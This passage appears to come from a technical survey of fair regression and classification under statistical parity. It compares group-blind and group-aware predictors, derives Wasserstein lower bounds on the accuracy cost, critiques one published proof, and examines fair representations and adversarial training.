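Guessing each person's group and applying the group-aware rule to the guess generally fails to achieve parity. In the degree example, the best guess is that every degree-holder is in A and everyone else is in B, which is right 75% of the time. The group-aware rule then leaves an average gap of 2.2 between the groups, compared with 5 for η. A gap remains because degree-holders in group B receive the adjustment meant for A, and the rule does not correct for these errors.

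### Losing the order within a group

The best group-aware predictor never reverses the order of two people in the same group, but a blind predictor usually has to do so to satisfy parity.

Suppose that η violates parity and that every CV occurs in both groups. Take a blind predictor that keeps the order of η within group A, so that a higher η always means a higher prediction. Since every CV occurs in group A, the predictor keeps this order in the whole population. The people below a given prediction are then exactly the people below some level of η. Because η violates parity, the share of people below some level of η differs between the groups. The same shares fall below the corresponding prediction, so the predictor violates parity too.

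The argument assumes that a higher η gives a strictly higher prediction. A predictor could avoid reversals by giving people with different η the same prediction, but its predictions could then change only at levels of η that have the same share of each group below them. In the degree example, group B has the larger share below every level between 35 and 55, so the only fair blind predictors without reversals are constants.

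Two applicants from that example show the difference. Their predictions under the best fair rules are:

| Applicant | η | Blind | Group-aware, if in A | Group-aware, if in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a degree | 44 | 49 | 41.0 | 47.3 |
| With a degree | 46 | 41 | 42.7 | 49.0 |

The blind predictor's prediction for the degree-holder is 8 lower than for the other applicant, even if both belong to the same group. The group-aware predictor ranks the degree-holder higher within each group, but its predictions for two applicants with identical CVs differ by 6.3 if one is in A and the other in B.

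A related difficulty arises when an employer uses predictions to make yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that the employer hires at a fixed pay y and that an applicant is worth η(x) on average, so each hire brings a gain of η(x) − y. The hiring rates of the two groups match if Δ averages zero among the people hired. The best blind rule under this constraint hires applicants with

η(x) > y + κ Δ(x),

where κ is the number that balances the two rates, with a random choice at the boundary if necessary. If κ is positive, the bar is higher for CVs that are more common in A and lower for CVs that are more common in B.

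Divol and Gaucher prove that a single fair score can produce all of these rules, with the employer only moving the cut-off, exactly when the decision sets are nested. Nested means that anyone the best fair rule hires at a high y would also be hired at every lower y. The squared error of a score adds up the losses from the yes-or-no decisions at all cut-offs, and if the sets are nested, one score can give the best decision at each cut-off.

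The best fair rules in the four-CV example aren't nested. At y = 48, the best fair rule is to hire the holders of CVs 1 and 4, for an average gain of 0.75 per applicant. It rejects CV 2, whose η is 60, because hiring CVs 2 and 4 would gain only 0.45. At y = 50, hiring CV 1 brings no gain, and the best fair rule is to hire CVs 2 and 4. Applying the two cut-offs to a single score can't produce both decisions, because CV 2 would have to fail the lower cut-off and pass the higher one. The best fair regression never predicts above 49.5, so a cut-off of 50 would hire nobody, although hiring CVs 2 and 4 is fair and has a positive gain.

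### Using group membership indirectly

The best fair blind predictor receives Δ(x), a rescaled probability of belonging to group A, as a substitute for S. Generali Lince and colleagues say that the optimal predictor "implicitly infers S".

Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018), in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, object to methods of this kind, which use group membership during training but not at prediction time. They argue that such methods still treat the groups differently, through features that correlate with membership, and that when those features reveal the group only partly, the methods also discriminate among members of the same group. They conclude that using group membership openly is preferable because it gives a better trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates. Their analysis concerns classification, but all three points hold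 in the degree example. The blind predictor lowers the predictions of degree-holders because most of them are in group A. This lowers the predicted salary of a degree-holder in group B by 5, although group B has the lower average salary, and raises that of an applicant without a degree in group A by 5. The accuracy cost is 25, compared with 7.4 for a group-aware predictor that satisfies parity.

One reason to use a blind predictor is that the law may forbid the use of S, or the data may not include it. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, cites Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts automated decisions based on data such as race or religious belief. A blind predictor also gives the same prediction to any two people with the same CV, while the group-aware predictor can give them different predictions if they belong to different groups.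 Anyone who thinks employers should always treat identical applications the same therefore has a reason to accept the blind predictor's additional error.

The two sides disagree about which comparison matters. The group-aware predictor preserves the order of expected salaries within each group, while the blind predictor gives identical CVs the same prediction across groups. Unless η is already fair or the features determine S, a designer who wants exact parity has to give up one of these properties. The blind predictor does not use S as an input, but a rule that lowers predictions for CVs common in group A is hard to describe as ignoring group membership, particularly if the designer calculated the adjustment from data on S.

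### Which predictor pays more for parity

A group-aware predictor doesn't have to use S, so the best fair one is at least as accurate as the best fair blind predictor. Requiring parity can still reduce accuracy more in the group-aware case, because the best group-aware predictor without the parity constraint is also at least as accurate as its blind counterpart.

Suppose that Y = X, where X is 0 or 1, and that the two groups are equally large. X equals 1 for three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B. Without parity, a predictor can be perfect whether or not it uses group membership. A blind predictor may randomise, but it must draw the predictions for everyone with the same X from the same distribution. Group A's predictions therefore mix the distributions for X = 1 and X = 0 in the ratio 3:1, and group B's mix them in the ratio 1:3. Parity requires these mixtures to be equal,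 which happens only if the two distributions are the same, so a fair blind predictor cannot use X at all. Its best prediction is 0.5 for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25.

The group-aware predictor can match people by rank within their group. The bottom quarter of both groups has X = 0 and the top quarter has X = 1, so their predictions stay the same. In the middle half, members of A have X = 1 and members of B have X = 0, and everyone gets 0.5. This raises the mean squared error by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Everyone in group A with X = 1 has the same inputs, so the predictor must assign 0.5 to a random two thirds of them. Without randomisation, the increase is also 0.25.

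The blind cost in this example doesn't depend on the size of the difference between the groups. If X equalled 1 for 51% of A and 49% of B, the blind cost would still be 0.25 by the same argument, while the group-aware cost would fall to 0.005. With 50% in each group, both costs would be zero. Exact parity can therefore force a blind predictor to discard a useful feature because of a tiny difference in how common it is. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) reports a similar sensitivity in simulations of classifiers. When the fairness requirement is loose, the blind and group-aware classifiers have similar excess errors. As it tightens, the blind classifier's excess error grows sharply, while the group-aware classifier's stays fairly stable.

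The comparison reverses if the features are unrelated to the group but the outcome is not, as in the earlier example of pay based on a test score. Suppose that Y = X + 1 in group A and Y = X − 1 in group B, and that the groups are equally large. The blind cost is again zero, because η(x) = x already satisfies parity. The best group-aware predictor has zero error without parity. Under parity, it averages the two groups' values at each rank, which also gives x. Its mean squared error is then 1, so the group-aware cost is 1.

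| Example | Blind error without parity | Blind error with parity | Blind cost | Aware error without parity | Aware error with parity | Aware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X, with X = 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Y = X ± 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree, with no noise in pay | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

In general, the blind cost minus the group-aware cost equals the error that blindness adds under parity minus the error that it adds without parity. The error that blindness adds without parity is the average over x of

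P(S=A | x) · P(S=B | x) · (f*(x,A) − f*(x,B))².

If the group adds nothing to the prediction once the features are known, this is zero and the blind cost is at least as large as the group-aware cost. If the features are independent of the group, the blind cost is zero and the group-aware cost is at least as large.

Zhao claims more generally that the group-aware predictor always loses more accuracy to the fairness constraint when outcomes contain no noise. Zhao's reason is that S makes the unconstrained predictor more accurate, while under the fairness constraint "these two search spaces become the same". The example with Y = X ± 1 fits the claim, and Zhao's paper includes a version of it with normally distributed features. The example with X equal to 0 or 1 does not fit, but it does not clearly refute the claim. Zhao's proof takes the group-aware predictor's loss of accuracy from a theorem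 that requires each group's outcomes to have a probability density, and outcomes of 0 and 1 have none.

The degree example meets that requirement if each applicant's actual salary equals η(x). Salary then has no noise and has a density in each group, and a change of units puts it in the range from −1 to 1 that Zhao assumes. The blind cost is 25 and the group-aware cost is 7.4, so the claim does not hold in general. The search spaces differ under parity because only a group-aware predictor can treat the same CV differently in the two groups.

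The proof is wrong because it compares the exact group-aware cost with only a lower bound on the blind predictor's error. The bound is the smaller group's share times the W2 distance between the groups' outcomes. It is correct, but its being no larger than the group-aware cost doesn't show which predictor loses more accuracy. In the degree example, the bound and the group-aware cost are both 2.72 as root mean squared errors, while the best fair blind predictor has a root mean squared error of 5. The abstract of the journal version, Zhao (2023), repeats the claim that the blind predictor loses less accuracy, without a condition on how the features relate to the group.

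## Which differences between groups make the cost unavoidable

The lower bound that Zhao used in the flawed comparison of costs is itself correct, and it requires only the outcomes in each group, with no features and no model. Let e_s be the error of a predictor g in group s, defined as (E[|Y − g|^p | S=s])^(1/p) for some p ≥ 1. With p = 1 it is the group's mean absolute error, and with p = 2 its root mean squared error. Every fair predictor satisfies

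e_A + e_B ≥ W_p(outcomes in A, outcomes in B).

W_p, the general form of the Wasserstein distance, averages the p-th powers of the gaps between equally ranked values and takes the p-th root.

Suppose the actual outcomes are 30, 40, 60 and 70 in one group and 45, 48, 52 and 55 in the other. The W1 distance between the groups is 11.5, so the two mean absolute errors of any fair predictor add up to at least 11.5. If the predictor is off by 4 on average in one group, it is off by at least 7.5 on average in the other.

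### Proof and simpler versions

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which holds for Wasserstein distances as it does for distances on a map. The direct route from A's outcomes to B's outcomes is no longer than a route that goes through A's predictions and then B's predictions. That detour has three legs:

- From A's outcomes to A's predictions. Pairing each person's outcome with their own prediction is one way to move the first distribution onto the second, and its length is e_A. W_p is the length of the shortest way, so this leg is at most e_A.
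- From A's predictions to B's predictions. Parity makes the two distributions identical, so the length is zero.
- From B's predictions to B's outcomes. This leg is at most e_B, for the same reason as in group A.

This argument holds whether or not g receives S, so the bound also applies to group-aware predictors. The abstract of the journal version describes it as a bound for "any attribute-blind fair regressor".

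In the extreme case, group membership determines the outcome, with Y = 0 for everyone in A and Y = 1 for everyone in B. Without parity, a predictor that uses group membership can be perfect. Parity requires the same distribution of predictions in both groups. Since |h − 0| + |h − 1| ≥ 1 for every prediction h, the two groups' mean absolute errors then add up to at least 1.

Two weaker versions need only the average outcome in each group, m_A and m_B. The average absolute gap over ranks is at least the absolute value of the average gap, which is the difference in means. Hence W1 ≥ |m_A − m_B|, and

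MAE_A + MAE_B ≥ |m_A − m_B|.

For squared error, a² + b² ≥ (a + b)²/2 gives

MSE_A + MSE_B ≥ (m_A − m_B)²/2.

If two groups have average salaries of 50 and 40, their mean absolute errors under a fair predictor add up to at least 10, and their mean squared errors to at least 50. An outsider could compute these bounds from published pay statistics. However, bounds based on means don't reflect any other difference between the groups. The two groups of four people above both average 50, so the bound from the means is 0 instead of 11.5.

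For more than two groups, Zhao suggests combining the bounds for all pairs. With k groups, each group's error appears in k − 1 of these bounds, so the errors sum to at least the total of the pairwise distances divided by k − 1. Three groups with average outcomes of 50, 40 and 30 and otherwise identical distributions have distances of 10, 10 and 20, so their errors sum to at least 20. If the inputs determine the outcome, a predictor can reach this minimum by shifting its predictions for the top and bottom groups to match the middle group's distribution, which gives errors of 10, 0 and 10.

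### When a predictor can reach the bound

If the inputs determine the outcome exactly, the regression function f* equals Y, and the best fair group-aware predictor meets the bound for p = 2 whatever the group shares are. At each rank, its prediction lies at p_B times the gap from A's value and p_A times the gap from B's. Taking root mean squares over all ranks gives

e_A = p_B · W2 and e_B = p_A · W2.

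The shares add up to one, so the errors add up to W2. In the salary example without noise, W2 is 10.2, and the errors are 3.06 in group A and 7.14 in group B. If the groups were equally large, both errors would be 5.1. The detour in the proof adds no length because the barycentre lies on the shortest path between the two outcome distributions. Zhao uses this fact in an appendix.

Blind predictors sometimes reach the bound too. In the example with Y = X ± 1, predicting X gives an error of 1 in each group, for a total of 2, which equals W2. But in the degree example, the best fair blind predictor has an error of 5 in each group, or 10 in total, while the bound is 5.44 if pay has no noise. Most of the blind predictor's extra error comes from the difficulty of separating the groups through their features, which the outcomes alone do not show.

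### Noise and approximate parity

When outcomes are noisy, the bound can be lower than the error that every predictor makes even without parity. In the salary example with normal noise, the W2 distance between the groups' actual salaries is 10.1. The regression function, which ignores parity, has a root mean squared error of 8 in each group, or 16 in total, so a lower bound of 10.1 on the total gives no information about the effect of parity.

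Zhao gives a separate version for this situation, which also allows the two prediction distributions to differ by up to a tolerance ε in Wasserstein distance. Let e*_s be the smallest error that any predictor achieves in group s, and let r_s = e_s − e*_s be the excess. For root mean squared errors,

r_A + r_B ≥ W2(μ_A, μ_B) − 2(e*_A + e*_B) − ε,

where μ_s is again the distribution of the regression function in group s.

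The proof uses a longer chain of distributions, from the regression function in A to the outcomes in A, the predictions in A, the predictions in B, the outcomes in B, and the regression function in B. The successive distances are at most e*_A, e_A, ε, e_B and e*_B. By the triangle inequality, these bounds sum to at least W2(μ_A, μ_B). Subtracting 2(e*_A + e*_B) from both sides leaves the excesses e_A − e*_A and e_B − e*_B, plus ε, on the left.

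In the salary example with exact parity, the right-hand side is 10.2 − 32 = −21.8. An excess can't be negative, so the bound is vacuous. The best fair predictor's actual excesses are 0.6 in group A and 2.7 in group B. When the noise is equally large in both groups, the bound is informative only if W2 is more than four times the noise standard deviation. In the salary example, the noise standard deviation would have to fall from 8 to below 2.55, and the inputs would then explain 94% of the variance in salaries instead of 63%. Few real predictions of individual outcomes come close to 94%.

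The noise terms enter only because the detour passes through the outcomes. Comparing the predictions directly with the regression function avoids them, as Le Gouic and colleagues do in their own lower bound. Let d_s be the root mean squared distance between g and f* in group s, so that d_s² is exactly the increase in that group's mean squared error. The shorter route from μ_A through the two prediction distributions to μ_B gives

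d_A + d_B ≥ W2(μ_A, μ_B) − ε.

The bound is vacuous only if ε is at least W2(μ_A, μ_B), in which case the regression function already meets the tolerance. Under exact parity, the bound in the salary example is 10.2. The best fair predictor reaches it despite the noise, with d_A = 3.06 and d_B = 7.14.

Both of these noise-adjusted versions measure the excess against the group-aware baseline, which is the best prediction for each group separately. For a blind predictor, the excess therefore includes the accuracy lost by not using S, even if parity itself causes no loss.

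### Equal outcomes with a positive cost

Zhao's bound for exact parity is zero when the outcomes have the same distribution in both groups, but the cost of parity can still be positive. Let the outcome Y be standard normal in two equally large groups, A and B. In group A, a test score X equals Y. In group B, X is standard normal and independent of Y, so the test predicts Y only in group A.

The regression function is X in group A and 0 in group B. One distribution has standard deviation 1 and the other is a single point, so W2² is 1 and the group-aware cost is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The best fair prediction is X/2 in both groups. The mean squared error rises in both groups, from 0 to 0.25 in A and from 1 to 1.25 in B. The best prediction for everyone in group B is 0, but parity requires B's predictions to vary as much as A's, so they vary with X even though X doesn't help predict outcomes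 in B.

The blind cost in this example is zero because the average outcome among everyone with score x, η(x) = x/2, already satisfies parity. The blind predictor and the fair group-aware predictor are the same and have an error of 0.75, while the best unconstrained group-aware predictor has an error of 0.5.

If the test score is instead missing for group B, the missing entry reveals the group, so blind and group-aware predictors have the same cost. That cost is 0.25 if predictions for B may be random. Otherwise, everyone in B must receive the same prediction, parity requires that same prediction for everyone in A, and the cost is 0.5.

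Economists have long separated these sources of inequality in models of statistical discrimination, in which an employer or lender uses group membership as evidence about an individual. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) distinguishes group differences in how common qualified people are from differences in how noisy the data are. It argues that the case for a group-blind rule may be misguided if the data on one group are systematically noisier. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) explains that best estimates vary less than the true values and bunch more tightly around the group's average when the data are less informative. In the test example, B's estimates all equal the group's average.

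Parity adds much less error when the difference in data quality is less extreme. Suppose outcomes have variance 1 in two equally large groups, and the features explain 64% of it in one group and 36% in the other. If the regression function's values are normal, their standard deviations are 0.8 and 0.6, and parity adds an error of 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.01. This is 1% of the outcome's variance, compared with 25% when the test is perfect for one group and useless for the other.

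### Unequal outcomes with no cost

Zhao's bound can also be positive when parity does not reduce accuracy. Suppose the features are uninformative and Y is normal with mean 0 in two equally large groups, with variance 1 in group A and 4 in group B. The W2 distance between the outcome distributions is 1, so the bound is positive. But the regression function is 0 for everyone, and a constant satisfies parity, so parity does not reduce accuracy for either kind of predictor. The root mean squared errors, 1 in group A and 2 in group B, come entirely from noise, and their sum of 3 satisfies the bound.

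Better data can raise or lower the cost of parity, and a higher cost doesn't mean that the fair predictor has become worse. In this example, if new features revealed Y exactly, the regression function would have standard deviation 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The group-aware cost would rise from 0 to 0.25, but the error of the best fair predictor would fall from 2.5 to 0.25. In the test example, a test that worked for both groups would remove the cost, since the regression function would equal Y, which has the same distribution in both groups.

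A difference in average outcomes cannot disappear in this way when the predictor receives S. The regression function's average in each group equals that group's average outcome, however poor the features are, so

group-aware cost ≥ p_A p_B (m_A − m_B)².

A gap in means is the only difference between two groups' outcome distributions that makes the group-aware cost positive whatever the features are. If the means are equal, the cost is zero whenever the features are uninformative.

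A blind predictor, which does not see group membership, may be unable to reproduce the same gap, so requiring parity need not reduce its accuracy. For example, if X has the same distribution in both groups, and Y = X + 1 in one group and Y = X − 1 in the other, the groups' average outcomes differ by 2, but requiring parity does not make a blind predictor less accurate.

### Features unrelated to the group

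If X is independent of S, as in the example with Y = X ± 1, every blind predictor is fair, including η, so the blind cost is zero. In *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) present this as one of two simple cases in which fair blind predictors are easy to describe, the other being when the features determine the group. They regard both as unrealistic.

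A blind predictor can satisfy statistical parity without losing accuracy even when its features depend on the group. Suppose pay depends only on the sum of experience and training, and members of group A average one more year of experience while members of group B average one more year of training. If each feature's distribution is otherwise the same in both groups, and the two features are independent within each group, the sum has the same distribution in both groups. The features help to reveal the group, but neither a blind nor a group-aware predictor loses accuracy by satisfying parity.

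Conversely, if the model is too simple, parity can greatly reduce accuracy even when the features have the same averages in both groups. Let Y = X in two equally large groups, with X normal with mean 0 in both and variance 1 in group A and 2 in group B. A blind linear predictor b + cX has variance c² in group A and 2c² in group B, so parity forces c = 0. The best fair blind linear predictor is therefore a constant, with a mean squared error of 1.5. The best fair group-aware predictor is linear within each group and has an error of 0.04. Chzhen and Schreuder give a version of this example with many features and conclude that fairness definitions should first be studied without restricting the type of predictor. An analyst who tried only blind linear models on such data would wrongly conclude that parity destroys all predictive power, because a non-linear blind predictor can keep some of it.

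### The exact condition

The group-aware cost is a weighted sum of squared distances to the barycentre, so it is zero exactly when the regression function f* has the same distribution in every group. For blind predictors, the cost is zero exactly when η has the same distribution in every group. If fair blind predictors could come arbitrarily close to η in mean squared error, their distribution in each group would approach that of η, so η would itself be fair.

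The table applies these conditions to two equally large groups. The "bound" column gives the W2 distance between the groups' outcome distributions, which is a lower bound on the sum of their root mean squared errors. The cost columns give increases in mean squared error.

| Example | Same Y | Same X | Same f* | Same η | Bound | Aware cost | Blind cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test useless for B | yes | yes | no | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
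| Test missing for B | yes | no | no | no | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uninformative X, variances 1 and 4 | no | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = X ± 1 | no | yes | no | yes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Experience and training | yes | no | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree, with no noise in pay | no | no | no | no | 5.44 | 7.4 | 25 |

If the inputs determine the outcome, f* is the same as Y, so the group-aware cost is zero exactly when the outcome has the same distribution in every group. With noise, a gap in average outcomes still implies that the group-aware cost is positive. If the averages are equal, the outcomes alone don't show whether there is a cost, and an analyst has to estimate the regression function f* and compare its distribution across the groups.

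### Who bears the cost

The average loss of accuracy can be small even if one group's loss is large. The best fair group-aware predictor moves each person in group s by a share 1 − p_s of the gap between the groups at that person's rank, so the group's mean squared error rises by

(1 − p_s)² · W2²(μ_A, μ_B).

With a 10/90 split, the minority's error rises by 0.81·W2² and the majority's by 0.01·W2². The average increase is (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01)·W2² = 0.09·W2². With the distributions and noise from the salary example, the minority's mean squared error would rise from 64 to 148 and the majority's from 64 to 65. The overall error would rise only from 64 to 73, because the minority is just 10% of the population.

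Zhao warns about the same effect after deriving a bound on the error in the whole population,

overall error ≥ min(p_A, p_B) · W_p.

This bound shrinks as one group becomes smaller, because the lost accuracy falls on a smaller share of people. Its proof writes the overall error as the weighted average p_A e_A + p_B e_B, which is exact only for mean absolute error. For p = 2, the squared errors are what average, so the overall root mean squared error is the square root of p_A e_A² + p_B e_B². That is never smaller than the weighted average, so the bound remains valid, but it is weaker than it could be. Minimizing the correct expression subject to e_A + e_B ≥ W2 gives

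overall error ≥ √(p_A p_B) · W2,

which is the exact group-aware cost when there is no noise. With a 10/90 split, the coefficient rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the published bound understates the smallest possible mean squared error ninefold.

A designer can shift some of the added error between groups by choosing a different common distribution. Chzhen and Schreuder allow this by using group weights that can differ from the population shares. The table shows the increase in mean squared error, in units of W2², for a 10/90 split.

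| Common distribution | Minority | Majority | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by population share | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Weighted equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The majority's own | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| The minority's own | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

The most accurate choice under statistical parity is very close to leaving the majority's predictions unchanged and moving all of the minority's predictions onto the majority's distribution. Sharing the loss equally between the groups almost triples the average loss across the population.

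Zhao proposes judging predictors by the balanced error rate, (e_A + e_B)/2, to avoid neglecting the minority. For root mean squared errors without noise, this rate is the same for every row of the table, because e_A + e_B = W2 even when the minority takes the entire loss. Averaging the two mean squared errors instead favours the equal split, as does the balanced error rate when both groups have the same positive amount of noise. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies a similar trade-off in linear regression, with fairness defined as equal errors instead of parity. Varying the weight on one group's error traces the best attainable pairs of group errors.

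A larger error can help or harm the people concerned. If the minority's regression-function values are lower at every rank, the best fair predictor raises its members' predictions by 90% of the gap. They gain from this error if the prediction sets a salary, but it could leave them with debts they can't afford if the prediction estimates how large a loan they can repay.

Blind predictors can also divide the loss equally. In *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, Chzhen and Schreuder rank each group's surplus by η and predict the unweighted average of the two surpluses' η values at each rank. People whose features are equally common in both groups keep η as their prediction. At each rank, the predictions for the two surpluses are then equally far from η. The rest of each group has the same features in the same proportions, so the mean squared distance from η is the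 same in both groups.

The paper left open whether another fair blind predictor could have a smaller error, and the four-CV example shows that one can. The equal-loss rule raises the mean squared error by 28.1 in each group, while the best fair blind predictor raises it by 32.6 in group A and 5.6 in group B, an average of 19.1. The increase is larger in group A because the most accurate matching makes a large adjustment for CV 2, and 95% of the people with that CV are in group A. Group size doesn't explain the difference, since the two groups are equally large.

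Chzhen and Schreuder argue against using their own predictor in practice, for much the same reason that Lipton and colleagues oppose blind methods. Members of a disadvantaged group whose features resemble the other group's receive the adjustment intended for that other group, and equal average errors hide this. Like Lipton and colleagues, Chzhen and Schreuder propose letting the predictor use S.

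## Whether a different representation can remove the cost

A representation is an encoding Z of the inputs that is used to make predictions. It can be a single score or the hidden layer of a neural network. A fair representation is independent of S, so every prediction that uses Z alone satisfies parity, whatever the intent of the person making it. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) describes a regulator that encodes the data once and a recruitment agency that then trains its own models on the result. A good encoding often makes prediction easier, but for a single known outcome it can't reduce the accuracy lost to parity.

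### Why no encoding beats the best fair predictor

An encoder turns the inputs into Z, and a predictor h turns Z into a number. Together they are a function of the original inputs, possibly with a random draw. If that function is fair, it is one of the fair predictors that the cost of parity already takes into account, so its error is at least that of the best fair predictor. Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024), in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, prove a more general result for classification. Even without a fairness requirement, encoding the inputs never lowers the smallest achievable error, because each code mixes people whose outcomes have different probabilities.

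Conversely, a fair representation can always match the best fair predictor. Let Z be the best fair prediction itself. Z is independent of S, so it is a fair representation, and an analyst who receives only Z can use it unchanged as the prediction. No function of Z is more accurate, since every function of Z is also a fair predictor. When there is one outcome to predict, requiring the whole representation to be independent of S, and not only the final prediction, therefore does not reduce accuracy any further. This holds for any loss, whether the encoder receives only X or both X and S.

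In the degree example, the best fair blind prediction is η − 5 for degree-holders and η + 5 for everyone else. Using this prediction as the representation Z makes Z uniform between 40 and 50 in both groups. Among people with Z = 44, half have a degree and an expected salary of 49, and the rest have no degree and an expected salary of 39. Their average expected salary is 44, so an ordinary regression of salary on Z returns Z. The cost is therefore 25, the same as for the best fair blind predictor. The encoder would have to receive S to reach the group-aware cost of 7.4.

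An encoding can still help a model that is too simple. In the earlier example with Y = X, where X has variance 1 in group A and 2 in group B, the best fair blind linear predictor has an error of 1.5. If an encoder divides X by the standard deviation of the person's group, the result Z is standard normal in both groups, and the linear prediction 1.21·Z has an error of 0.04. The error falls because the encoder uses S, which lets the model apply a different linear function of X to each group. The remaining 0.04 is the group-aware cost, which no encoding can reduce. Limited data can also produce apparent gains. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) suggests that removing some demographic information reduces overfitting by acting as regularisation, and that earlier reports of benefits may reflect this partial removal.

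### The within-group rank as a representation

When the encoder may use S, the within-group rank U is a fair representation that adds no error beyond that of the best fair prediction. U is independent of S if there are no ties, and the average outcome at rank u is Σ p_s Q_s(u), which is the best fair prediction.

An analyst can thus find the best fair predictor by regressing the outcome on U, even without knowing about parity. The table shows how the smallest achievable error in the salary example depends on what the analyst receives.

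| Information the analyst receives | Smallest mean squared error | Is every prediction fair? |
|---|---|---|
| CV and group | 64 | no |
| Rank and group | 64 | no |
| Rank only | 85.84 | yes |
| Best fair prediction only | 85.84 | yes |
| Nothing about the applicant | 174.2 | yes |

Rank and group together are as informative as the CV and group because Q_s(U) is the original regression-function value. The guarantee for U covers only predictions made from U alone. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) points out that when one organisation's fair output becomes one of several inputs to another organisation's model, the other inputs may reveal the group and undo the adjustment.

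The encoder has to make all the inputs jointly independent of S, so checking each input separately is not enough. Suppose one input is the result of a fair coin toss, and the other records whether the toss matches the person's group, with heads standing for A and tails for B. Each input alone is independent of S, but the two together determine it.

Xu and Strohmer address the problem by changing the training outcomes as well as the features. They require the new features to be independent of S, and the best prediction of the new outcome from those features and S to be independent of S too. In the salary example, one way is to encode each CV as its rank and replace each actual salary Y with Y + g* − f*. At every rank, the new salaries have the same average in both groups, so a model that receives S gains no accuracy from it. The protection fails if the recipient also has the original salaries.

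### The bound for yes-or-no outcomes

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a simple limit on classifiers that use fair representations. Let b_s be the base rate of group s, the share of its members with Y = 1, and let e_s be the classifier's error rate in that group. If the classifier satisfies parity, then

e_A + e_B ≥ |b_A − b_B|.

To prove this, let r be the share of people who receive a "yes", which parity makes equal in the two groups. In group s, the average of |Y − Ŷ| is at least the absolute difference between the average of Y and the average of the prediction Ŷ, so e_s ≥ |b_s − r|. Adding the two groups gives

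e_A + e_B ≥ |b_A − r| + |r − b_B| ≥ |b_A − b_B|.

At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. The proof uses the same triangle-inequality argument as Zhao's bound for regression, because W1 between two yes-or-no distributions equals the difference in their rates of "yes". It doesn't depend on how the classifier produces its answers, so the bound holds for any encoder and for a classifier that uses the raw data.

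The Adult dataset, a common benchmark drawn from the 1994 US census, shows where the bound comes from. In it, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.197. Suppose for now that the features determine who the high earners are, and rank each group with its high earners first. The top 11.3% of both groups are high earners, and the bottom 69.0% of both are not. In the remaining 19.7% of each group, every man is a high earner and no woman is. A classifier that uses only the rank must treat men and women in this range alike. If it gives them all the same answer and classifies everyone else correctly, it misclassifies either all the men or all the women in the range, and the two error rates add up to exactly 0.197.

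Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculate that a fair representation in this noiseless case must lose information about Y equal to |b_A − b_B| times the entropy of S, which is its uncertainty in bits. The formula follows from the ranking, because the outcome is uncertain only in the middle range, where it depends entirely on whether the person is a man or a woman. In the Adult data, S has an entropy of 0.91 bits, so the loss is 0.18 bits, out of 0.80 bits of uncertainty about income.

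The features don't determine income. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network without any parity requirement, and its error rates already sum to 0.275. We therefore can't infer from the lower bound of 0.197 how much parity would add to the error on this dataset.

### Approximately fair representations and adversaries

Trained encoders rarely achieve exact independence. Zhao and Gordon measure the remaining dependence with the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. If Z has total variation distance δ between the groups, then

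e_A + e_B ≥ |b_A − b_B| − δ.

A yes-or-no classifier outputs "yes" for some set of codes. By definition, the fraction of people whose codes fall in any such set differs by at most δ between groups. The classifier's pass rates therefore differ by at most δ, which lowers the bound from the triangle inequality by at most δ. A fairer representation has to raise this lower bound on the joint error but not the error itself, although Zhao and Gordon conclude that it implies a larger joint error. For example, an encoding that keeps only the group is as unfair as possible and may still predict badly.

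A small δ also limits the unfairness of numerical predictions. If all predictions lie within a range of length R, the W1 distance between the groups' predictions is at most δR, because only a share δ of the mass has to move, and by at most R. With δ = 0.05 and predicted salaries between 20 and 80, W1 is at most 3, and so is the difference between the groups' average predictions.

A prediction that is nearly fair in Wasserstein distance can still be an unfair representation. Suppose we round the best fair salary prediction to two decimal places and add 0.001 for everyone in group B. The Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions is only 0.001, so the prediction is practically fair as a salary. As a representation it is entirely unfair, because an analyst can read the group from the third decimal place and the within-group rank from the rest, and then almost recover f*. The equivalence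 between fair predictors and fair representations therefore still holds approximately when small violations of fairness are measured in total variation, but not when they are measured in Wasserstein distance.

Many methods try to make a representation fair by training an adversary, a model that guesses S from Z, while the encoder learns to make the guesses fail. This bears on parity because any yes-or-no rule based on Z is also a guess about the group. If the guess is right with probability a, averaged over the two groups, the groups' pass rates differ by 2a − 1. The best possible adversary has a = (1 + δ)/2.

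An adversary that succeeds therefore proves unfairness. If it is right 60% of the time, some decision rule based on Z has a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups. Failure is much weaker evidence of fairness. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), an early work on the method, bounds a classifier's parity gap by how well a given class of models can separate the groups, so the bound covers only classifiers in that class. The bound also requires the best adversary in the class, which training may not find.

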